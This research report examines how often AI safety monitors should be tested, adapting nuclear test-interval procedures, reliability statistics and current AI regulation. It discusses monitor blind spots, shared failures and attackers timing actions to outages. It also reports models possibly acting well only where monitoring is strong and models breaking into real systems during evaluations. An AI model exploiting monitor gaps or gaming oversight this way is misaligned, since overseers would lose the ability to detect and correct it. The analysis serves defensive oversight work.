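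For AI monitors, this could quickly find a kind of action that a set of checks handles badly. It cannot estimate the average miss rate, because the auditor deliberately picks difficult cases. The experiments looked only for weak groups that made up at least 5% of cases, but a dangerous blind spot could be much rarer.

A second test decides whether the system has passed the audit. The auditor must set a minimum number of cases in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before reaching that minimum. A pass means only that this auditor's search did not settle on a weak group. In the paper's simulations, auditors who sampled by a fixed plan often passed systems with a known weakness. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any existing weakness.

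#### Sharing failure records

Nuclear operators already share failure records. Cofre-Martel and colleagues took their pump failure data from RADS, a web application for American reliability data. But even shared records can leave the failure rate uncertain. The five complete failures of digital control systems in the ICDE database are consistent with a rate anywhere from one every five group-years to one every 36.

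To estimate λ, an AI equivalent would have to record how long each monitor ran, including monitors that never failed. To estimate β, it would have to record which other checks each failure disabled and what those checks had in common. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm and near harm from AI systems, so they are unlikely to include a month-long monitor outage that led to no harm. An operator needs to know about such outages to set a test interval.

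Companies may hesitate to reveal when their safeguards were off, partly because attackers could use the details. A shared database could delay each entry until the fault is fixed and list the type of failure without naming the company.

### Very rare failures

For the most dangerous failures, an operator may want a probability so low that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate it. Two papers from the early 1990s made this argument about software in aircraft and nuclear plants.

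Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight-control system that must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They examined two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. Using data from a real program being debugged, they calculated that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

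The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing each hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1%. To narrow that range, engineers would have to measure how often two versions are wrong together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program were wrong together far more often than would be expected if they failed independently.

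Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, they calculate that the chance of it surviving a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a year without failures, a monitor has a 50% chance of surviving another year and a 1-in-13 chance of failing within a month. To have the same 50% confidence that a system will survive a billion hours, an observer needs to see a billion hours without failures or start with strong reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process is a strong enough reason. Even if a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success.

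#### How far the argument applies to monitors

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems would qualify.

Faster testing may solve part of the problem for an AI monitor. The agent it watches might attempt something harmful once a month, but a tester can replay thousands of harmful cases in an hour. Testing for a joint miss rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases, which is feasible if someone can supply that many realistic and different ones. Replaying cases faster does not make outages from bad updates or expired passwords happen sooner, so the limits on λ and β remain.

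*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British defence ministry, defends measuring software reliability on practical grounds. It accepts that the methods will not suit all software, but argues that not using them where they do could mean missing chances to reduce risk. This does not answer the argument about one-in-a-billion targets, but most decisions about monitors involve much larger probabilities.

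In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about 20 years. They stood by their main point but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. What engineers can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, more of the doubt is about the test software and whatever decides which answers are right. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that some people had used their argument to excuse certifying software without any measurement. They thought a calculation that shows how little anyone knows about a system before it enters service is useful in itself.

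Salako and Zhao show that doubts about the tests can outweigh the results. Suppose a nuclear protection system must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. By the usual calculation, which assumes that test results are independent, 99% confidence requires between 10,000 and 100,000 clean tests. If the results are strongly correlated, a system that falls short of the target could have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

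They then calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify while allowing a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. This confidence rose at first as clean tests accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long run without a failure increasingly suggests that the tests are too easy or that the grader cannot detect a failure. An operator whose monitor has passed 50,000 tests without a miss should therefore check the tests before using the result to lengthen the interval between tests.

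A related method depends less on strong starting beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask assessors to state only the beliefs they can justify, such as how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. Salako and Muhammad then calculate the lowest chance of future success consistent with those beliefs and the test results. This estimate is cautious only about what the assessor did not specify. It can still be too high if the stated beliefs are too optimistic or the tests are correlated.

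#### Forecasting rare failures of AI

Unlike most older software, a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers can measure the probability of a bad answer even when the first few answers are good. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability for many requests, such as attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew. Fitting a line to the ten highest results on a suitable scale let them forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

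"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of its forecasts for the single worst request, 34% were too low. The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set and that users do not adapt to what they learn.

Jones and colleagues studied models that answer requests rather than monitors, but an operator could try the same approach on language-model judges. The tester would estimate each judge's probability of allowing each harmful case. On a given case, the random variation in two separately run judges should be independent, so the tester could multiply their probabilities for each case and average the products over all the cases. This would estimate the joint miss rate even if the judges never missed the same case in a single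 run. It would not reveal kinds of cases missing from the set, and it would add nothing for a rule layer, which always returns the same verdict on a given case.

Another approach is to search directly for rare bad outputs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a chosen behaviour without waiting for it to occur by chance. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which draws outputs from the model until enough show the behaviour, then trains the model further on those. The first examples still have to occur by chance, so the baseline is slowest for the rarest behaviours.

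## A procedure for choosing and revising the interval

Few AI operators will have enough records to determine λ or β before they must choose an interval, so they need a way to choose cautiously and revise later. NEI's 2007 guidance, NEI 04-10, sets out such a procedure for US nuclear plants. Plant licences used to fix the interval for each test, and owners needed the regulator's approval to change one. An owner who adopts the procedure can change most intervals without that approval, although the licence still specifies what the tests must check.

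### How US nuclear plants change an interval

The plant first checks whether it has promised the NRC to keep the current interval. It then normally proposes the next longer standard interval, so a monthly test becomes quarterly, a quarterly test moves to every six months, and a six-month test becomes yearly. A plant that wants a larger increase would usually make it in phases. After one extension, the plant can propose another only when the equipment has passed three tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months.

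Engineers next estimate how much risk the longer interval would add. To do this, they must decide which failures depend on the interval. A pump may seize while it stands idle, which becomes more likely the longer it waits. It may also break from the stress of starting, which is as likely after a week as after a year. Suppose a pump with monthly tests fails to start in 1% of attempts. With quarterly tests, it would fail in 3% of attempts if all its failures came from standing idle, but only 2% if half came from the stress of starting. Engineers must use the higher figure unless they have evidence for such a split.

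The calculation must also include common-cause failures. Engineers raise the probability of these failures by the same factor as the probability of separate failures, unless they can justify a smaller increase.

The plant compares the result with limits on *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents a year that would seriously damage the reactor's fuel. A single change must add less than 1 in a million a year. All changes under the procedure must together add less than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant's total must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can leave.

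Engineers then repeat the calculation with the rates of both separate and common-cause failures tripled. For typical equipment, a rate at the upper end of the plausible range is about three times the average. If the tripled case exceeds a limit, the plant can still go ahead, as long as the original calculation passed and engineers can give good reasons. They might show that experience with similar equipment gives no sign that a longer interval makes it less reliable.

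A panel makes the final decision. It includes the plant's maintenance experts, the test coordinator and a specialist in the equipment. Besides the calculations, the panel considers past test results, the manufacturer's advice and whether frequent tests catch early damage that could lead to a common-cause failure. Staff monitor the equipment after the change. If it fails a test, they assess whether the longer interval contributed, and if so, the panel must restore the previous interval.

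In *Risk-Informed Optimization of Surveillance Test Intervals*, Sirén and Jänkälä (2016) reviewed 57 test intervals at the Loviisa plant in Finland, using the plant's own method. They allowed all the changes together to add at most 1% to the plant's risk. Staff had found about a third of past failures without a test, for example from alarms, so the calculation treated only the other two-thirds as depending on the interval.

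The review recommended extending 27 intervals, 19 of them from four weeks to 12. One extension lowered the calculated risk because the test required staff to stop cooling the fuel pool. Another 12 intervals stayed the same because extending them would have added too much risk. For some of the rest, a longer interval would have moved all the tests of redundant equipment into the annual refuelling shutdown, ending staggered testing and greatly increasing the risk of common-cause failures.

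### Changes since 2007

The NRC approved the procedure, NEI 04-10, in September 2007, and later guidance has not replaced it. The NRC revised its guide behind the risk limits in 2018 and its guide on test intervals and repair times in 2021, according to its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. In 2023, Muhlheim and colleagues still described NEI 04-10 as the method that plants must apply. They write that in practice plants at most double an interval in one step. This is stricter than allowing a move from monthly to quarterly, which triples the interval.

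The NRC has also made the procedure easier to use. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* reports that the regulator dropped its view that interval changes needed a further review, which would have applied to 270 changes. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would widen the use of core damage frequency. Plants could use it to show that a modification, test or experiment does not need prior approval, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

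According to a notice in the Federal Register (2009), the procedure covers only tests scheduled by the calendar, not those triggered by an event or by the equipment's condition. A plant therefore cannot use it to drop a test required before every startup. For AI monitors, the equivalent would be the test after each update.

### A proposed procedure for AI monitors

An AI operator could adapt these steps in the way proposed below. No operator has tried this, and the steps' use in nuclear plants does not show that they would work for AI.

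1. List the checks and everything they share, such as settings files, model providers, logging systems and on-call staff.
2. Choose the largest fraction of time for which the agent may run without a working check.
3. Start with a short interval, such as a day, or an hour if the test is automatic.
4. Calculate the unguarded time with an upper bound for β, then again with λ tripled. Both results must meet the limit.
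5. Whatever the interval, test after every change to a monitor or to anything that several monitors share.
6. At most double the interval in one step, and only after three passes in a row that each follow an update. Someone outside the agent's own team must approve the extension.
7. After a shared failure, return to the previous interval at once and investigate afterwards.

In step 2, the operator could compare unguarded time with the harm that gets past working monitors. About 1.3% of harmful actions got past both Yang's rule layer and Opus judge. Limiting unguarded time to 0.1% would increase that share by less than a tenth. If the agent attempted something harmful once a month, at times unrelated to outages, an attempt would get past two working monitors about once in six years and would happen while no check was working about once in 80 years. A much stricter limit on outages would therefore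 require many more tests for little benefit.

Step 4 is stricter than the nuclear procedure, which lets a plant exceed the limit in the tripled case if it has good reasons. Those reasons usually come from long experience with similar equipment, which few AI operators have.

In step 6, three passes alone would be weak evidence. Three daily tests of a monitor cover only three days, during which nobody may have changed anything, whereas three quarterly tests of a pump cover nine months. Counting only passes that follow updates helps, but a monitor that breaks in 30% of updates would still pass three times in a row about a third of the time. Requiring three passes can expose a very unreliable monitor, but the operator must rely on the calculation to limit the remaining risk.

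### A worked decision

Suppose a company guards its coding agent with a rule layer and a language-model judge. Every day, an engineer tests each check by planting a harmful command and confirming that the alert reaches the person on call. Each test takes 20 minutes, so the tests take about 240 hours a year. The team wants to test every two days instead.

The two checks run on different software but share a settings file and on-call staff. The company has run ten similar pairs for two years. In that time the ten judges had ten hidden failures, one of which also disabled the rule layer paired with it. The best estimates are therefore 0.5 a year for λ and 10% for β. With 95% confidence, β is below about 40%. (The earlier range for one shared failure in ten went up to 45% because it allowed for errors in both directions.) These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that rule layers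 fail as often as judges.

If the engineer tests both checks on the same day, every two days, then T is 2/365 of a year, or 0.00548. The fraction of time without a working check is

βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3 = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.00548/2 + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.00548)²/3 ≈ 0.055%.

This meets the 0.1% limit. With λ tripled to 1.5 a year, the result is 0.165%, which exceeds the limit, so the company rejects the plan. The record puts λ below about 0.85 a year with 95% confidence, and the plan would just pass at that rate. The team could therefore object that tripling is excessive, but the bound assumes that the new pair is no worse than the other ten.

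Staggering the tests solves the problem. The engineer can test the rule layer one day and the judge the next.

| Schedule | Unguarded time | Unguarded time with λ tripled | Hours of work a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks every day | 0.027% | 0.082% | 243 |
| Both checks every two days | 0.055% | 0.165% | 122 |
| Each check every two days, staggered | 0.027% | 0.083% | 122 |
| Each check every four days, staggered | 0.055% | 0.166% | 61 |

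The company chooses to test each check every two days, with the tests staggered. This takes half the work of testing both checks daily and gives almost the same protection. The company adopts this schedule on the condition that the engineer tests the other check immediately if one fails a test, and that the agent stops if both are down until one works again.

To extend the interval to four days, the company would have to show that β is below about 23%. Nine more judge failures would be enough if none were shared, but the ten pairs would take nearly two years to produce that many. Giving each check its own settings file could justify a lower β sooner, if the people approving the change agree that the file is the main shared cause.

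The calculation also assumes that the test can reveal every shared failure. If the test missed one in ten, and only a quarterly drill could find those, the missed failures alone would leave the agent unguarded 0.25% of the time. The company should therefore insert faults and measure what share of them the test catches before it relies on the calculation.

Now suppose that another judge failure also disables the rule layer beside it, so that the record contains two shared failures out of 11. Repeating the calculation shortens the longest acceptable interval only from 2.4 days to 1.9, because one more failure changes the estimates little. But the cause may still be present. At Salem, both breakers failed again three days after their first joint failure. The company should go back to testing both checks every day until it has found and removed the cause. It should also immediately test every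 other pair that might be affected.

### How far the comparison with nuclear plants holds

#### No agreed limit on risk

US nuclear plants calculate core damage frequency, and the NRC has agreed limits for it. AI has no equivalent. An agent's harmful action might be deleting a folder or breaking into another company's network, so two operators could reasonably choose very different limits.

Basing the limit on the joint miss rate also gives operators with poor monitors a looser limit. If two monitors each missed 10% of harmful actions, the same reasoning would allow nearly 1% unguarded time. Loviisa's 1% cap was also relative, but the plant had a detailed estimate of its total risk. The American procedure limits total risk as well as the increase in risk.

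*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the total risk from an AI system. It adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, which nuclear engineers use to calculate core damage frequency. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. For an AI system, assessors start from what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how each could lead to harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity. There is too little history for exact probabilities, so they use broad bands, such as powers of ten. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

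An operator could use these bands to choose a tolerable risk, and reviewers could challenge the written assumptions. But the bands are too broad to determine an interval. If λ is between 0.1 and 1 per year and β is 0.4, the longest interval that meets the 0.1% limit could be anywhere from 1.8 to 18 days.

#### Few records and frequent changes

Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that standard reliability calculations are insufficient for AI. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as they can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. Further training and new releases keep changing the system, so an average time between failures may apply to a version that no longer exists.

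According to NEI, a nuclear plant may need years to confirm that a longer test interval has not reduced reliability. A company may replace the model behind its judge several times in that period. Muhlheim and colleagues expect records for newer digital equipment in nuclear plants to be limited too, and they used a protection system called Eagle-21 as an example partly because plants had run it for about 30 years.

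This objection is weaker for calculating outages than for calculating misses. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that engineers can analyse traditional software part by part when its modules are well defined. Many monitor outages come from faults in that kind of software, such as a wrong setting or a broken connection. A miss happens when a working judge fails to recognise a harmful action, and that depends on the neural network.

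#### Adversaries

The nuclear risk models include fires and earthquakes, which happen whether or not the protection is working, but an attacker might wait until it is down. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system could discover and exploit failure modes that nobody had anticipated.

Tripling the failure rate does not allow for this. In the worked decision, the agent is unguarded 0.027% of the time. If attackers are 50 times as active during those periods, about 1.4% of harmful requests arrive while no check is working, which is about 17 times the figure in the tripled case. We cannot tell from records of accidental failures whether the right multiplier is 50 or 5,000.

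#### Using bounds and judgement instead of data

A defender of the comparison could reply that nuclear plants sometimes lack good data too. If the risk model cannot represent the equipment, engineers may argue qualitatively that a longer interval adds negligible risk. They may also calculate a cautious upper bound on the added risk, which must be no more than a tenth of the usual limit for one change.

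*Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nguyen and Kitzmiller, 2016) gives an example of each. The first is a proposal to test certain valves every 36 months instead of every 18. The valves add a chemical to the water sprays inside a reactor's containment building to help remove radioactive iodine from the air after an accident. The chemical cannot prevent core damage or turn a large release into a small one, so the longer interval would not affect either risk measure.

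In the second example, an interlock prevents people from opening both doors of the building's airlocks at once. The analysts assumed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and multiplied it by the chance that the interlock would fail and the chance that people would leave both doors open.

Bounds work well for AI outages too. An operator who knows nothing about β can set it to 1, which in the running example means testing about every day and a half. With hourly automatic tests that detect every outage, the operator would meet the 0.1% limit even if both checks failed together 17 times a year.

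The reply fails when the operator needs to limit harm as well as unguarded time. The airlock calculation started from an upper limit on how often core damage could occur, but nobody has a comparable limit for how often an AI agent will attempt something harmful or how much damage it could do in an unguarded hour. A panel's judgement is a poor substitute if its members have never seen the kind of failure they are judging.

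Relying on bounds also weakens the combined limit on all changes. Under the nuclear procedure, changes that a plant justifies in words or with a bound do not count towards that limit. A plant with a detailed risk model can tolerate this exemption, but an AI operator might have to justify nearly every change this way, and the limit would then restrict almost nothing. The operator should instead add up the bounds for all its changes and apply the limit to the sum.

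## What AI developers and regulators require today

US nuclear plants must test their safety equipment at intervals that a regulator can inspect. The rules for AI developers mostly set deadlines for reassessing risk or updating a published policy. A developer could meet many of those deadlines without testing the safeguards on its live products with any harmful requests.

Part of the reason is that most of these rules grew out of tests of models, not safeguards. A model evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon. A safeguard test measures whether a classifier or other check stops the model from giving that help. A model evaluation stays useful as long as the model stays the same, but one change to a settings file can make a safeguard test out of date. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of a new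 evaluation with every sixfold increase in the computing power behind a model and every three months of further training. Under those criteria, switching off a classifier would not prompt a new evaluation.

### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with those duties.

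*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and to review their whole safety framework every year. Both must happen sooner if something seriously undermines the earlier conclusions. When developers evaluate safeguards, they must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people could get around or disable them, and whether they may become less effective.

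Of these rules, this comes closest to a legal duty to retest safeguards, but the six-month interval applies to the risk assessment as a whole. Between reports, developers choose their own trigger points for lighter evaluations. The code sets no separate interval for testing a live classifier with harmful requests.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model and how it uses outsiders to assess them. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), the main duties include updating the framework annually and reporting to the state on catastrophic risk. The reports cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

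SB 53 sets no test interval, but it could make a developer's own interval enforceable. A developer can be fined for failing to follow its published framework, so a promise in that framework to test every monitor monthly would become a legal obligation. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason not to publish such a promise.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* (February 2025) is voluntary. Developers who follow it plan how they will reassess their safeguards after release, including how often and which events should trigger an extra assessment. The misuse safety case described earlier is an example of such a plan.

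In the United States, NIST AI 800-4 surveys problems and sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops that included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found that best practices, tested methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. The report does not contain an accepted testing interval that a regulator could adopt.

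### What the companies promise

Anthropic's main policy promises a report on overall risk every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi notes that the company promises only to "work towards" regular outside review of these reports and can change the policy at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes evaluations of the offline monitoring of its internal agents and a section on that monitoring's limitations. An Anthropic risk document from April also included evaluations of this monitoring.

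Anthropic has a much more specific rule for isolating test environments. Since its models broke into real companies' systems, Anthropic has asked partners to check before every hacking evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and it does the same internally. Checking before every evaluation suits this kind of failure because each new environment can bring a new mistake.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a report on safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may need a new report if it significantly changes how it deploys the model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies on a written case that the safeguards are adequate, and staff can revise this case after release as they learn more. Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

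| Rule or policy | Interval or trigger | What it covers | Who does the testing | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (July 2025) | Every six months for the most capable models, or sooner after important changes | Overall risk, including whether safeguards work | Developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries, where necessary |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Framework yearly; internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Framework and risk assessments; no specific safeguard test | Developer, which must explain how it uses outsiders | Framework and release reports, but not the reports on internal risks |
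| UK guidance (February 2025) | Developer chooses | Safeguards against misuse | Developer | Developer chooses |
| NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026) | None | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Anthropic's main policy (2026) | Every three to six months | Overall risk, including evidence about monitoring | Anthropic, with outside review as a goal | Report, with redactions |
| Anthropic's rules for hacking tests (August 2026) | Before every evaluation | Isolation from the internet | Whoever runs the evaluation | No promise to publish |
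| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Before release and after significant changes; framework yearly | Safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, and outsiders if it thinks the release warrants it | Summary with major releases |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | No fixed interval for safeguards | The case that safeguards are adequate | Google DeepMind | Summaries with some releases |

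### No allowance for shared failures

None of the intervals in the table is based on a failure rate. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires developers to measure how often their safeguards fail together, so a company with three independent checks has the same schedule as one whose three checks all read the same settings file.

Suppose a developer tested the two checks in the running example only when a six-month report was due. If the checks failed independently, the agent would have no working check about 2.1% of the time. If 40% of each check's failures also disabled the other, the figure would be about 5.8%, or 21 days a year. The EU code's dates are meant for reassessing risk, not catching outages, but a developer that used them as a test schedule would far exceed the 0.1% limit in either case.

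Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem and, since the hacking incidents, has added live monitoring, clearer instructions to the model and stronger isolation as backups to the environment's configuration. These safeguards differ enough that they should not all fail for the same reason, but the company has not published an estimate of how often that would happen.

A report can also be published on time and still omit a check that has failed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, left out the failed classifiers on the company's contractor platforms. More frequent reports would have helped only if one had prompted someone to list the platforms and test each one.

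### METR's judgement of Anthropic's evidence

METR's October 2026 review is a rare outside assessment of a developer's evidence about its monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026.

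But they agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

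This matters for test intervals because monitoring that is good enough for a model that could do little damage may be inadequate for its successor, even if the monitor hasn't changed and still passes the same tests. A more capable model is therefore another reason to retest, with harder cases.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its monitors and ran no new tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the company's feedback did not change the review's conclusions.

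IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic admitted in its filing to go public that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. The company's August risk report also warned that models may have a better understanding of how they are monitored than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, a model could behave well wherever the monitor is strong, and the monitor's record would overstate its reliability.

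Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the August report. According to the news article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the review described the report as mostly candid, but criticized it for making one section more reassuring than the full record justified and for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair. The criticism is useful, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer because it may share blind spots with the company's monitors.

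### Assessors inside the companies

In a June progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to judge the risk from misaligned models than the usual practice of assessing one model when it is released to the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot of this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered the AI agents that the companies use internally. A company may replace or reconfigure the monitors on such agents many times between public releases.

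On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff continuing access to its internal systems. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have company computers, a place to work and nearly the same tools as the company's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each arrangement has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

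Security specialists disagreed about how much Anthropic's six assessors could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and predicted they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

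Krell's objection is strong for red-teaming and for judging whether a company's reasoning about risk is sound, because both take experts a long time. It is weaker for outages, which can be tested quickly. If planting a harmful case and following the alert takes 20 minutes, as in the worked decision, one assessor could test 24 routes in an eight-hour day. Doing that every month would take a small part of six people's time, and the company's engineers would not know which cases to expect.

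The assessors would need permission to send such tests as well as read records. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, they would have found no logs, but a planted request would have revealed the problem.

Access does not guarantee that the public will learn the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded assessors. It therefore does not show how the new terms will work. Test dates and pass rates might be easier to publish than research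 plans.

METR is not fully independent either. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but its work depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models.

### Should the law fix an interval?

The main argument for a fixed legal interval is that it is easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company tested each monitor in March without judging a complicated argument about risk. A company under pressure to release a product cannot quietly postpone the test or relax the rule by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, dropping promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be a good reason for the company, but outsiders cannot rely on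 an interval the company can change.

Common dates would also make companies easier to compare, but only if they ran similar tests. Two companies could both report a quarterly pass even if one sent 500 harmful cases through every product and the other only checked that its monitoring software was running.

The argument against setting a fixed testing interval by law is that no single interval suits every developer. In the running example, with tests every three months, two checks would both be down 0.5% of the time if their failures were independent, but 2.7% of the time if 40% of failures were shared. A law strict enough for a developer whose checks share failures would require many unnecessary tests from one whose checks are independent, while a law designed for independent checks would let shared failures leave both checks down too often. A company that replaced its judge the day after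 a quarterly test could also run a broken one for three months and still comply.

US nuclear plants can now change most test intervals themselves, but this is weak support for the critics because the plants gained that freedom only after decades of fixed intervals had produced failure records. AI developers lack such records, so letting each company calculate its own interval today would mean accepting estimates of λ and β that nobody can check.

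A better rule would set a maximum interval between tests and require extra tests after changes, much as the EU code already does for risk reports. For example, the law could require a developer to send a known harmful case through every route at least once a month, and again after any change to a monitor or to anything that several monitors share. Such tests cost little, so a company whose checks are independent would lose almost nothing by running more than it needs. A company whose checks share causes of failure would have to test more often than the maximum interval requires, and an assessor could ask to see how it calculated its own interval.

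The same monthly deadline would work badly for red-teaming. Red-teaming can take weeks, so the deadline would encourage quick, shallow attempts, and when a new attempt is useful depends on what attackers have learned and what the agent can now do. A law could instead require the developer to publish in advance what will trigger a new round of red-teaming, and let outside assessors start their own tests.

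Companies could also treat a legal maximum interval between tests as the norm, testing monthly because the law allows it even when their own figures show they should test weekly. The limit would cover only the routes that someone had listed, so the list needs an independent check as much as the tests do.
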